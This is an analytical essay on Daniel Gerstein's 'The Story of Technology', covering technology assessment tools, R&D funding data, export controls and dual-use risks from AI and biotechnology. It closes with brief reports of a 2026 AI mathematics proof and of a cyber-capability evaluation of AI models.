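# Daniel Gerstein's "The Story of Technology" (2019) on managing emerging technologies

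## Gerstein's career and the book's account of technology up to 2019

*The Story of Technology*, a book by the American national security specialist Daniel M. Gerstein, is about how technologies develop, combine and spread, and whether governments can manage them. Prometheus Books published it in October 2019 with the subtitle *How We Got Here and What the Future Holds*. Gerstein had by then spent decades in the army and in government, including several years helping to decide which technologies his employers should develop or buy.

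Perlego's e-book listing, *Story of Technology*, gives the book's three parts as "Foundations", "Managing Technology" and "The Future". According to the publisher's description in the same listing, the central question is roughly whether people will go on developing new technologies merely because research shows that they can, or will first consider the effects on individuals, societies and the world. The book focuses mainly on biotechnology, artificial intelligence and the Internet of Things (everyday devices and sensors connected to the internet).

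In a November 2019 talk, which SMA's *Technology and National Security* (2019) summarizes, Gerstein broke the question into smaller ones. What is technology and where does it come from? Can anyone manage it? How much caution should go with discovery? What can we learn about the future from technology's history, and how can people shape a future that at least doesn't threaten humanity? His slides for the talk, titled *The Story of Technology*, add a line about what this means for US security and defense, which reflects his own perspective.

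### From the Signal Corps to RAND

Gerstein trained as an engineer at West Point and served in army communications units. According to the curriculum vitae that the U.S. House of Representatives (2017) published, he ran the Army Transformation Office in 2000 and 2001, where his duties included evaluating technologies for the army. He then commanded a 1,600-person communications brigade and set up the first cybersecurity center for the US military command responsible for Latin America.

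Gerstein earned a doctorate in biodefense in 2008. He recalled at a campus event, described in George Mason University's *Book Talk*, that he turned his dissertation into a book on bioterrorism and that the Obama administration hired him because of it. From 2009 to 2011 he was the Pentagon's principal director for countering weapons of mass destruction, and he managed his office's positions on the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons and on an international arrangement to limit the spread of missiles. His 2019 slides list treaties and export controls among older tools that may or may not still work.

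Between 2011 and 2014 Gerstein was deputy and then acting under secretary of the Science and Technology Directorate, the research arm of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Of all his posts, this one influenced the book most clearly. He oversaw a budget of more than $1.1 billion, five laboratories, and projects ranging from equipment for firefighters and police to cybersecurity and biological defense. In December 2014 he joined RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government.

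In the preface to *Tech Wars*, a sequel, Gerstein (2022) calls himself an operator and "perhaps even an accidental technologist", a description that also fits the earlier book. At George Mason, he said his role had been to carry messages between the laboratory and policymakers and to tell each side when an idea would not work. ElFarmawi (2022), in a *Book Review* for a technology education journal, reports that Gerstein chose the developments in the earlier book for their connection with his work at DHS. The book therefore presents the history of technology from the viewpoint of a large public customer, and it opens with definitions that such a customer needs.

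### Science, technology and the steps between

Barnett, a strategist who knew Gerstein from the Pentagon, writes in the 2019 blog post *"The Story of Technology" is the best book I've ever read* that the book distinguishes science from technology, research from development, and innovation from transformation.

Science, in ElFarmawi's summary, seeks to understand natural and some social phenomena through observation, experiment and analysis. Technology aims at use. Publishers Weekly's *The Story of Technology* quotes the book's definition of technology, "the practical application of knowledge", and gives its starting point as the hand axes and large cutting tools of almost two million years ago. Because the definition refers to "knowledge" rather than "science", it covers those axes, whose makers knew how stone breaks but had no theory of why. Technology in this sense is far older than science.

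Research and development (R and D) is work to create new capabilities for operational or economic reasons. Research usually means producing knowledge, and development means turning it into something that works. In an interview with American University about the book's sequel, Gerstein also distinguished "connected" research, which is aimed at current operational problems, from "disconnected" research, which is aimed at needs that don't exist yet. After the Second World War, the United States decided to fund a mix of the two.

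ElFarmawi reports that the book defines innovation as the process of turning an idea into a good or service, often to solve a given problem. Transformation is a change to every part of a technical paradigm. For example, a new radio is an innovation, while an army that reorganizes around instant communication has gone through a transformation.

Satellite navigation, which Gerstein mentions in his slides, illustrates all six terms. A receiver works out its position from the time that radio signals take to arrive from several satellites, which requires very exact clocks. The science is the physics of atoms, which made such clocks possible. The research includes Roger Easton's early work on atomic clocks and navigation by time, which his son Richard, co-author of a history of the subject, recounted on the podcast Crazy Wisdom. Development followed in 1973, when Colonel Bradford Parkinson and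 a team of Air Force engineers designed the Global Positioning System (GPS), as The War Horse's *Trump Budget Cuts Threaten DOD Innovation* recounts. The full constellation of 24 satellites came into operation in 1995, according to *The Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2021).

GPS led to more than one innovation. The military used it to build weapons that could strike fixed coordinates in any weather, day or night. Civilian products became possible after 1983, when Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner and President Reagan authorized civilian access to GPS, a decision that WTOP's *America 250* (2026) credits with turning a military capability into global infrastructure. Mapping services such as Google Maps and Waze came much later. GPS also transformed both military and civilian life. Every branch of the US military now relies on it for navigation, timing, logistics and synchronizing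 encryption, and Weeden (2025) writes that billions of people use satellite navigation every day, many without knowing it.

Events were less orderly than the vocabulary suggests. Reagan made his decision about GPS in 1983, American forces proved the system in the Gulf War of 1991, and it was not complete until 1995. An official who waited for the finished system before asking who else might use it would have asked twelve years after Reagan's decision.

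### Dual use, disruption and wider access

From this history Gerstein draws three trends, which his slides compress into one line: technology is "inherently dual use, increasingly disruptive and highly democratized".

A dual-use technology has both peaceful and harmful, or civilian and military, purposes. For example, the same navigation signal can guide a bomb or an ambulance. Calling technology "inherently" dual-use is a strong claim. If every technology has a harmful use, the label doesn't help a government decide which ones to control. Officials have to ask how much harm each technology could do, how easily, and who could use it that way. Gerstein seems to accept this, since his slides call for a risk framework and for weighing use and misuse together early in a technology's life.

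In ElFarmawi's account of the book, a technology is disruptive if it can transform an industry or create a completely new one. This is a problem for governments because their laws and agencies were built around the old industries. In the American University interview, Gerstein described a 21st-century world run with processes and organizations from the 19th and 20th centuries, under 18th-century laws.

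The democratization of technology is the spread of powerful tools to small groups and individuals as those tools become cheaper and easier to use. ElFarmawi describes it mainly as wider access across the world's population, but Gerstein also sees a threat in it. When asked at George Mason whether the book was a warning, he said that technology excited him, but that there had never before been "this much power available to individuals and non-state actors". In the slides he goes further and writes of individuals with "state-like capabilities".

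GPS supports that only in part. A hiker with a phone can use a service that once belonged to armies, but cannot build the satellites or switch them off. Use of the technology has spread, but still only a few governments build it. Gerstein's phrase is a much better fit for tools that people can copy or modify themselves.

The three trends rest on Gerstein's argument that each technology is a collection of earlier ones, and that each generation improves on the last. GPS combines rockets, satellites, radio, atomic clocks and computers, and has become a component of the smartphone. Gerstein uses "convergence" to mean combining separate technologies into new ones that do more than the parts could alone. Convergence makes control harder, because a government that restricts a finished product still has to deal with parts that are on general sale.

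Gerstein also uses "convergence" in a more ambitious sense. Barnett quotes him on "the convergence of multiple fields", with the potential to alter human existence fundamentally. Technologies almost undeniably contain other technologies, as the first axe with a handle already did, but the claim that whole fields will now merge with such results is a forecast that needs separate evidence. Gerstein leaves some of this open, asking on one slide whether the S-curve, the usual graph of progress that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off, still describes technologies that converge.

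### Who pays for research

Gerstein supports his claim that governments have lost ground mainly with funding figures. According to his slides, the government's share of US R&D funding fell from about 65% in 1960 to about 24% in 2015, when industry paid for about 67%. Over the same period, the US share of the world's R&D fell from 70% to 26%.

Official sources support Gerstein. *The Global Research and Development Landscape* (Sargent and Gallo, 2021), a study for the US Congress, gives almost the same figures for 1960 and continues the series to 2019. The latest numbers come from *Discovery* (2026), by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the federal office that counts research spending. In the table, the 2015 row is from Gerstein, the 1960 and 2019 rows are from Sargent and Gallo, and the 2024 estimates are from NCSES.

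| Year | Federal share of US R and D funding | Business share of US R and D funding | US share of world R and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 65% | 33% | 69% |
| 2015 | 24% | 67% | 26% |
| 2019 | 21% | 71% | 30% |
| 2024 | 19% | 75% | 29% |

The figures in the last column count only members of the OECD, which are mostly rich countries, and a handful of others. This makes the world total smaller and the US share larger, so the column does not show an American recovery after 2015. Within NCSES's own series, the US share fell from 39% in 2000 to 31% in 2010 and 29% in 2024, while China's rose from 5% in 2000 to 30% in 2024. In Gerstein's slides, China was second in 2015, spending $409 billion against $497 billion for the United States. By 2024 China was slightly ahead, at $1.028 trillion against $1.009 trillion.

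One caution about the long comparison is that federal R&D funding also grew. Sargent and Gallo find that it more than doubled after inflation between 1960 and 2019, while business funding grew to more than 15 times its 1960 level. Inflation-adjusted figures in NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* put federal funding in 2024 at about two and a half times the 1960 amount.

Starting in 1960 also makes the argument look stronger than it is. Before the Second World War, the federal government paid for almost no research. Its share was 54% in 1953 and peaked at 67% in 1964, and defense and space flight accounted for most of the growth in federal spending from 1955 to 1966. Much of the developed world, meanwhile, was still recovering from the war. The year 1960 was therefore near the peak of an unusual period, and a reader who takes it as normal will overestimate what governments have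 lost.

In 1960 US defense research made up 36% of the world's R&D, and Sargent and Gallo observe that the Pentagon's investments shaped the path of technology in many fields. By 2019 that share had fallen to 3.1%. Companies choose projects by market size, and a firm with customers worldwide can do without a Pentagon contract. Gerstein tells his former employers that they can no longer dictate all the terms and must become "better consumers", with more technical expertise of their own and quicker ways to buy than the federal purchasing rules allow.

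The government owned the GPS satellites, so a president could open the system to civilians by a single decision, and for years the military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than its own. No official has that kind of direct control over a product that a company developed with its own money. The government has to pass a law, write a contract or persuade the company. Gerstein stresses in his slides that multinational corporations also complicate controls on the spread of science and technology. The laboratory, the factory and the customer may each be in a different country.

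The imbalance is especially large in AI. NCSES puts American companies' spending on AI research and development at $65 billion in 2023. Federal agencies committed about $11 billion in fiscal 2024 to all computer and information science R&D. The categories do not match exactly, because some federal AI work is probably counted as engineering or under another heading, but the gap would remain even after a large correction.

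The federal government still has the most influence over early-stage research. In 2024 it funded 40% of US basic research, more than business did, and 52% of the R&D that universities carried out. Gerstein gives the example of messenger RNA in the American University interview. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was funding some messenger RNA research around 2010, a decade before the technology became the basis of COVID-19 vaccines.

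Funding a technology does not guarantee that anyone will consider its risks in advance. Gerstein lists the internet and GPS among the technologies that the US government did much to fund. In the same interview, he says the internet's designers prioritized sharing information and gave much less attention to security. He attributes today's ransomware and theft of money and intellectual property largely to that choice.

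## The book's method for judging how mature a technology is

To weigh a technology's risks in advance, officials need to know how far along it is. If they act very early, they may restrict something that would never have worked, and if they wait until it is on sale, they have fewer ways to influence it. Buyers face a similar timing problem. According to a library's catalogue record, Gerstein's book has a chapter called "Assessing technology" and an appendix titled "Framework for assessing technology development and availability".

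Gerstein's framework is meant for assessing how a technology is likely to develop, when people will be able to use it, and why it might succeed or fail. Barnett writes that it connects a technology's practical availability to how government and industry manage it. According to the publisher's description, Gerstein also identifies the attributes a successful technology should have and the pitfalls its developers should avoid.

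Neither account lists the attributes or the pitfalls. ElFarmawi's *Book Review* doesn't either, although it mentions tools and techniques that make inventions reliable, reproducible and accurate. Tara O'Toole, a former head of the DHS directorate, writes in an endorsement that the book explains how to get from scientific discovery to "user-friendly applications". These qualities are sensible but too general to help an official choose which of two promising devices to fund.

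In his slides, Gerstein offers the S-curve as a way to think about development and names five management tools: technology readiness levels, horizon scanning, forecasting, portfolio management and the military's capability development process. According to a reader's 2021 blog post, he also draws on the "hype cycle", a graph by the consultancy Gartner in which expectations of a new technology soar, collapse and then recover as people learn what it is good for. The hype cycle tracks opinion, so a technology's place on it is weak evidence of whether the technology works.

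### The S-curve and its formula

The simplest formula for an S-curve is the logistic function. Gerstein's slides give no formula, so the one below and all the numbers that follow are an illustration and not Gerstein's:

adoption at time t = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Here L is the ceiling, k is the growth rate, t0 is the midpoint, when adoption reaches half the ceiling, and e is about 2.718. Suppose everyone who could use a technology eventually does, so L is 100%. Suppose also that k is 0.5 a year and the midpoint comes in year 10. In year 4 the exponent is −0.5 × (4 − 10) = 3. Since e³ is about 20, adoption is 100% / (1 + 20), or roughly 5%. It reaches 50% in year 10 and 95% in year 16.

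In *2015 Steinmetz Lecture*, Conway (2015) described how technological ideas spread, using an equivalent formula with a starting value instead of the midpoint. Growth is nearly exponential at first and slows as the ideas have less room left to spread. Conway's historical example was electricity, which by the 1890s was spreading quickly through industry, commerce and transport.

The slowdown is easy to miss in advance. In the example, adoption grows by a factor of 1.6 between years 4 and 5. A forecaster who assumed that this rate would continue would predict that adoption passes 100% by year 11, but in the example it reaches only 62% that year.

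Even a forecaster who knows the curve will bend can't tell from early data where it will level off. The table compares the first example with a technology that has the same k but a midpoint in year 8.5, and that only half the population will ever want.

| Year | Ceiling of 100%, midpoint in year 10 | Ceiling of 50%, midpoint in year 8.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 4.8% |
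| 10 | 50% | 34% |
| 16 | 95% | 49% |

No realistic survey could distinguish the two technologies in the first four years, even though one ends up with about twice as many users. Better data may not exist that early. *A Framework for Critical Technology Assessment*, from NNCTA, a network of researchers who study how to assess important technologies, notes that the data available depend partly on a technology's stage on the S-curve. Assessors therefore have the least evidence early on, when a forecast would be most useful.

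Some S-curves track performance, such as the speed of a chip, and others track adoption, as in the example. A technology can be near the top of one curve and near the bottom of the other. Gerstein's slides refer to "technology development", which suggests performance, but the book's framework also covers availability.

An adoption curve can also fall after reaching its ceiling, but the logistic formula has no term for one technology replacing another. An article in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat describes British broadcast licences, which people needed for each successive technology. Licences for an older technology peaked and then disappeared as a newer one took over, with no stable division between them.

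### What convergence does to the curve

The formula treats L and k as fixed, but progress in another field can change both. This helps explain why Gerstein doubts whether the S-curve still describes converging technologies.

Gene sequencing shows how advances in computing can speed up another technology and extend its uses. Many sequencing machines read DNA as a huge number of short fragments, which software then pieces together. Faster processors and better algorithms make each run cheaper and quicker to analyze. Cheap storage permits uses that a sequencing machine alone could not support. In OODA Loop's interview *Dan Gerstein and Lance Mortlock on Technology Futures and Scenario Planning*, Gerstein imagined a database of 327 million American genomes that researchers could search for links between genes and disease, a project that would need computing as much as biology.

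A technology that looks mature can start growing quickly again if its possible market expands. Suppose a technology has 95,000 users out of a possible 100,000, with k still at 0.5. On a logistic curve, the growth rate is k times the number of users times the unfilled share of the market, or about 2,400 new users a year. If progress in computing doubles the possible market to 200,000, the rate rises to about 25,000 a year. An official who had classified the technology as mature would have to reassess it.

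One alternative is to use several curves, as Gaines and Shaw at the University of Calgary did. They explained how computing and genetic engineering developed using successive tiers of learning curves, with each tier forming part of the industry's infrastructure. Their approach is closer to Gerstein's view that every technology is a collection of earlier ones. It also fits the advice in *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* that policymakers look at what drives or slows several fields at once, since none develops in isolation.

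An analysis that uses more curves is harder to prove wrong. Each curve adds its own ceiling, speed and midpoint, so with enough of them an analyst can fit almost any history in hindsight. A single S-curve is probably most reliable for one component with a known physical or market limit. For a combination like AI and biotechnology, it can help organize questions but is a poor basis for predicting dates.

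### Readiness levels and the other tools

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) avoid the problem of the ceiling by asking only what a technology has already done. NASA developed the scale for space equipment, and other agencies adapted it. The catalogue record shows that the book includes the US Defense Department's definitions as an appendix. In simplified form, the nine levels are:

| Level | What the developers have achieved |
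|---|---|
| 1 | They have observed the basic principles |
| 2 | They have worked out a concept or a possible use |
| 3 | Experiments support the critical parts of the concept |
| 4 | The main components work together in a laboratory |
| 5 | The components work together in realistic conditions |
| 6 | A prototype works in realistic conditions |
| 7 | A prototype works in the setting where people will use it |
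| 8 | The finished system passes its tests |
| 9 | The system works in real operations |

The scale gives scientists and buyers a common answer to whether a technology works. After a successful laboratory test, a scientist can truthfully say that it does, but a fire chief who needs equipment next month should be told that it is at level 4. The levels only rank stages of development. A project may go from level 3 to level 4 in a month and then take ten years to get from level 6 to level 7, so a rating doesn't show when a technology will be ready.

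A rating also applies only to a particular use. By the end of the Gulf War of 1991, GPS had met the test for level 9 by working in real military operations, but this did not earn the same rating for a receiver small and cheap enough for a phone. The problem grows when technologies converge, because a product made entirely of proven parts may still be unproven as a whole.

Horizon scanning and forecasting address future developments, which TRLs do not cover. Horizon scanning is a regular search for early signs of change, for instance in scientific papers, patents and new companies. Forecasting is more precise, and the definition used in the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) covers predictions of when an invention will appear, how well it will perform and how fast it will spread. Forecasters usually choose a method based on the data and experts available,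 so forecasts for new fields often rely on expert opinion.

In a 2024 RAND report, Gerstein and Erin Leidy forecast that AI would very likely still be narrow, meaning limited to particular tasks, at the end of a ten-year period. NISO's *Artificial Intelligence and Critical Infrastructure (Rand Analysis)* (2024) summarizes the report.

Portfolio management means judging projects as a group, so that quick improvements can balance long shots and managers can move money away from failures. The book has an appendix on how the DHS directorate reviewed its own portfolio. If a manager funds ten independent projects, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89%. But if all ten succeed or fail with the same new battery, that chance drops to 20%. Convergence makes such shared dependencies more common, so a portfolio may be less diverse than it looks.

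The military's capability development process is known as DOTMLPF-P, for doctrine, organization, training, materiel, leadership and education, personnel, facilities, and policy. Equipment falls under only one of these, materiel. A radiation detector at a port, for example, is of little use until officers know what to do when the alarm sounds, have somewhere to inspect the container, and have legal authority to open it. Of Gerstein's five tools, this one comes closest to assessing whether an organization can use what it buys.

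### Demand, cost and law

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) do not measure commercial success. The supersonic airliner Concorde carried paying passengers from 1976 to 2003, which puts it at level 9, the highest. But only British Airways and Air France bought it. Tickets and fuel were expensive, and the United States had banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Adoption Readiness Levels (ARL) Framework* is meant to fill this gap. It has 17 dimensions in four groups. "Value proposition" covers whether the technology does what customers need at a price they will pay, and "market acceptance" covers the nature of demand and the strength of existing competitors. "Resource maturity" covers the inputs needed to produce the technology, and "license to operate" covers non-economic societal obstacles at the local, state or national level. Concorde would have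 scored badly in at least three of these groups. Users can convert the results into a score from 1 to 9 and compare it with the TRL, but the department considers the separate dimensions more useful than the total because they identify the actual barrier.

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tried the framework on redox flow batteries, which store energy in tanks of liquid, and the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, adapted it to assess whether insurers could cover new climate technologies. The department presents these as success stories, reporting better planning and clearer discussions of risk, but it gives no figures on whether technologies with high scores spread faster. In the oil industry, a paper summarized by the Society of Petroleum Engineers also applies a wider test, counting a technology as successful only if it is commercially viable and meets its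 users' needs.

Gerstein's emphasis on operational use answers part of this objection. He says in his slides that technology development focuses on solving operational problems, and a project that starts from a firefighter's problem has at least one likely user. *Developing Requirements for Technology-Driven Products*, a white paper from the consultancy ArgonDigital, similarly distinguishes technology "push", where developers build what is possible and hope for a market, from requirements "pull", where they start from a proven need. It argues that pull is much more likely to succeed. That is plausible for the next radio or protective suit, but requiring a proven need would have been a poor rule for messenger RNA, which DARPA funded long before anyone needed a COVID-19 vaccine.

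A real need also doesn't guarantee a market. The firefighter may want the device, but the city may not be able to afford it, or no factory may be able to supply it. In the OODA Loop interview, Gerstein said that society now pulls information technology forward and that chief executives and shareholders are the main drivers. An assessment built around an agency's operational problems will miss much of that demand. Gerstein's 2024 RAND reports have a better design because they treat demand and legal obstacles as separate factors alongside technical maturity.

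Law is also difficult because it changes more slowly than technology. Gerstein pointed out in the interview that patents last 20 years while information technology changes every 18 months, and that governments regulated drones only after some had nearly hit commercial aircraft. Those drones worked and people were buying them, so they would have scored well on technical readiness and on most measures of adoption. The Energy Department's framework treats public objections as a risk to deployment, because its purpose is to help technologies reach the market. A high score on both scales therefore means that a technology is likely to spread. Officials need a separate risk framework for misuse, which Gerstein's slides also call for, to decide whether that spread is desirable.

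## AI, biotechnology and whether dual-use technology can be controlled

Gerstein thinks misuse matters most in AI, biotechnology and the Internet of Things. He expects these three, as they converge, to change people themselves, while most technologies change what people can do. He writes of changes to "the very essence of human existence" (quoted in Publishers Weekly).

### What Gerstein fears from each technology

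In his 2019 slides, Gerstein links each technology to something people regard as their own. AI could alter how we see human perception, judgment and creativity. Biotechnology could alter the human germline, the DNA that parents pass on. The Internet of Things could turn people into "nodes in the network", supplying data whether or not they mean to.

Gerstein divided AI into three stages. Narrow AI handles limited tasks, general AI would have the full range of human abilities, and super AI would exceed them. He expected "direct competition" between people and AI systems soon, and noted that some would say it had already begun. He suggested that people might keep the tasks that need creativity, compassion and judgment, while machines took over optimization, repetitive actions and calculation. Teams of people and machines might do the rest.

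In *Future Shock*, the journalist Sharyl Attkisson asked Gerstein about wars that drones and robots might fight almost alone. He answered that full automation takes "the human dynamic out of the equation" and might make war too easy to fight. A government that sends machines mostly has to find the money, without having to answer to soldiers' families. This worry is most convincing when a rich country attacks a much weaker one. If the opponent could strike back at cities, the attacker would still be risking its people's lives, though they would be civilians. Gerstein offered no evidence from past wars, and a full account would also include the soldiers whose lives the machines saved.

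On biotechnology, Gerstein distinguished curing disease from choosing traits. He told Attkisson that almost any mother would want doctors to cure an inheritable disease in her child. Requests for blue eyes, height or superhuman strength raise a harder question. The question is hardest for germline editing, which changes DNA in eggs, sperm or embryos, because descendants who never agreed to the change would inherit it along with any mistakes.

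The line is clear in extreme cases but not in those between them. An edit that halved an embryo's future risk of a heart attack would not cure an existing disease, yet few people would class it with an edit for eye color. A law would need either a list of permitted conditions or a body that decides case by case, and Gerstein proposed neither in the interview.

In Gerstein's example for the Internet of Things, an employer rejects a job applicant because a device once recorded an angry outburst and AI software classified the applicant as having a temper. The applicant might never find out. This scenario depends on the convergence of the two technologies, since the device only supplies the recording and the AI interprets it.

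Genetic data adds to the problem. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes a 2023 breach at the ancestry-testing company 23andMe that exposed data from millions of users. Someone could use AI and such data to identify genetically similar groups, although the center considers a weapon aimed at one group technically difficult for now.

### Why the older controls weaken

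Gerstein lists arms control, national laws, international nonproliferation regimes, patents and export controls, and asks whether methods from before the digital age can still work. Each has a weakness. Treaties bind governments, but companies now fund most research. National laws mostly apply only within a country's borders, and a nonproliferation regime works only if the main supplier countries agree on what to withhold. Patents let owners sue competitors, but they also disclose how the invention works, and the threat of a lawsuit is unlikely to deter a terrorist.

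The problem is easiest to see with export controls. The table compares controls on a machine, such as a DNA synthesizer, with controls on a file, such as the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

| | Machine | File |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing the border | Customs officers can open the crate and check the license | The sender can upload it from anywhere |
| Making another copy | Someone has to build a second machine | Copying costs almost nothing |
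| After one illegal transfer | The recipient has one machine, which needs parts and service | The recipient can pass it to everyone |
| Reversing the mistake | The supplier can refuse spare parts | Nobody can be sure of deleting every copy |

Enforcement that stops 95% of illegal transfers would work well for machines but fail almost completely for files, because files can be copied. Suppose smugglers make 100 independent attempts. About five machines would get through, but if the smugglers were sending a file, the chance of at least one copy getting through would be more than 99% (1 − 0.95^100), and one copy can supply everybody.

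*The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2023), from CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland, supports much of Gerstein's case. It notes that emerging technologies are largely intangible and that the private companies behind most innovation often resist government control. Governments now worry about conventional warfare as well as weapons of mass destruction. This makes controlling trade in these technologies a much bigger task, because a technology useful to ordinary armies usually has many more legitimate buyers than one useful only for building nuclear weapons.

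But Gerstein's phrase "pre-digital" is slightly misleading. *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America* traces US export controls on unclassified technical data and know-how to between 1917 and 1945. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration tried to limit what the Soviet Union could learn from American universities, and academics resisted. Export law has therefore long covered knowledge, but digital copying has made it much harder to enforce. In the 1990s, for example, the US government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption and largely failed because algorithms and code were easy to move.

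Governments can still try to control the machines that a file needs. Advanced AI depends on advanced chips, and the United States restricted China's access to them. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in the Hoover Institution paper *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, describe how Chinese engineers responded by tailoring their software to the hardware they had. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that shocked US policymakers. The controls did not stop China from producing competitive AI. Controlling hardware can delay the spread of a technology, but the length of the delay depends partly on how well engineers can work around the missing hardware.

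### Acting early, and the case against it

Gerstein proposes that governments consider a technology's use and misuse together, early in its life, and choose different measures for different technologies. If one office funds a device and another reviews its dangers years later, the second can only object to a finished product. A company still designing a DNA synthesizer can have it check each order against a list of dangerous sequences, but adding that check to thousands of machines already in laboratories would be much harder.

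The Belfer Center's recommendations are a good example of matching controls to the technology. They divide AI-enabled biology into three layers, which are AI models, biological data and manufacturing. Private auditors licensed by the government would audit the models. Companies that make synthetic DNA would screen every order longer than 50 nucleotides (the units of a DNA strand), and buyers of sensitive laboratory equipment would need approval. Each measure applies at a point where officials can identify who is responsible. A malicious customer could still split an order among several suppliers, so the center also recommends a central system to detect the fragments.

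The main objection to acting early is a dilemma named after David Collingridge, a British historian of science. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology is easy to change early on, but nobody then knows enough about its harms, which become evident only as people deploy it, expand it and build social and economic arrangements around it. Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies* quotes Collingridge's 1980 summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the need is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. The internet's weak security, which Gerstein traces to early design choices, is a good example. Stronger security would have been easiest to add when the network linked only a few institutions, but its designers had little reason then to expect ransomware.

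Langan Riekhof and Lin add a further difficulty. They find that a technology can surprise governments at any point in its life, and they give examples from several stages:

- The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, at least five years earlier than US intelligence had estimated. American officials knew what the weapon was and still got the timing wrong.
- Consumer drones started as cheap platforms for aerial photography, and soldiers in Ukraine later used them to direct artillery and drop grenades.
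- Asbestos worked well in many industrial products before researchers discovered that it causes cancer.

In their view, the greatest risk may be failing to anticipate how people will use a technology, rather than failing to forecast the technology itself. An early review of the hobby drone would probably have covered collisions and privacy but not the use of drones to drop grenades. In his slides, Gerstein recommends identifying "the point" in a technology's life when dual-use concerns are likely to arise, but there may be several such points.

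Gerstein's approach would still allow officials to repeat the early review whenever the price drops sharply, a new group of users appears or someone combines the technology with another. Some misuses are also obvious from what a device does, and firm early rules make sense for those. For example, the designers of a machine that makes DNA to order can know before they sell the first one that it can make a pathogen's DNA. For less certain harms, a government can start with measures that are easy to reverse, such as a duty to report or a license that expires. Langan Riekhof and Lin themselves recommend developing norms and protocols before technologies emerge.

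This reply is weaker for harms that arise only from mass use. A reviewer who looked at Facebook when it was a site for college students would have had little reason to expect it to become a global source of news, and by the time that role was clear, people and businesses depended on the site.

### Which prescriptions are specific enough to act on

Gerstein's most concrete prescription is faster government procurement. He names existing routes, including In-Q-Tel, a venture capital firm that invests for US intelligence agencies; the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit; and a type of agreement that avoids most federal purchasing rules. Officials could use these immediately. But they mainly help a government obtain technology sooner, and they help control it only to the extent that a customer can influence the design.

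Gerstein also wants more technical expertise in government, though in his slides he doesn't give numbers or identify the agencies that need it most. The DeepSeek case supports him. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that R1 did not shock most AI researchers, because publications, patents and commercial activity had shown China's progress. They attribute policymakers' surprise to infrequent contact with researchers in universities and industry. Regular meetings with those researchers might therefore have helped as much as new staff.

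Red lines are the least developed idea. In the slides Gerstein asks whether there are lines that nobody should cross, and he told Attkisson that we have to think about which technologies or activities to stay out of altogether. He did not list any. The Belfer Center's proposal on DNA orders, by contrast, specifies a length, a duty and the companies that have to carry it out. A red line on germline editing would also have to specify which edits are forbidden, whom the ban binds and what happens to someone who ignores it.

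Some norms and standards are easier to apply than others. The slides cite a Pentagon advisory board's October 2019 goals, which call for AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Testing whether a system is responsible is much harder than testing whether it is traceable, which an engineer can do, for example, by checking whether its records show which data led to a decision.

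The book also stresses education. ElFarmawi's *Book Review* reports Gerstein's fear of a generation that is adept at using technology but doesn't think about the harm it might do. The proposed remedy is to teach innovators to foresee and avoid risks in new products. This is sensible but slow, as a student who starts an engineering degree now may not run a laboratory for twenty years. Education also doesn't reduce a company's incentive to launch before its competitors.

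### Three of Gerstein's claims in 2026

Gerstein's suggestion that creative work might stay mainly human has already proved wrong in mathematics. On December 2, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a proof by an internal Claude model that settles the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades.

Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that every complex linear transformation of a space with finitely many dimensions has an eigenvector, a vector that the transformation only multiplies by a number. The line through that vector is an invariant subspace, because the transformation maps it into itself. This lets mathematicians break a complicated transformation into simpler pieces.

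The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear transformation of a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space, roughly an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles, has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. In infinite dimensions, a transformation can have such a subspace without having an eigenvector. For example, the transformation that turns each list (a, b, c, …) into (0, a, b, …) has no eigenvector, but it maps every list that starts with zero to another list that starts with zero. Claude proved that the answer to the problem is no by constructing a transformation with no such subspace. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), by Go Check Yourself, reran the computer-checked version, which passed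 three separate proof checkers.

No routine calculation would have found this, because there is no finite list of transformations to search. Few mathematicians would hesitate to call the work creative if a person had done it. We learn less about judgment from the proof, because nothing can check a border officer's decision to believe a traveler the way a computer can check a proof.

Gerstein's suggestion can also be read as a claim about what AI should not do. In the slides, he describes tasks as "reserved for humans" and asks which human qualities we wish to retain. A society can decide that only a judge may sentence a defendant, even if software predicts reoffending more accurately. No theorem can refute that decision, but the society then needs a reason other than "machines can't do this", such as the need for a person to be accountable for the sentence.

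Gerstein's second claim is that dual-use technology gives individuals "state-like capabilities". The best recent evidence comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the British government's AI Security Institute built to test whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, even though it has no deliberately planted way in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

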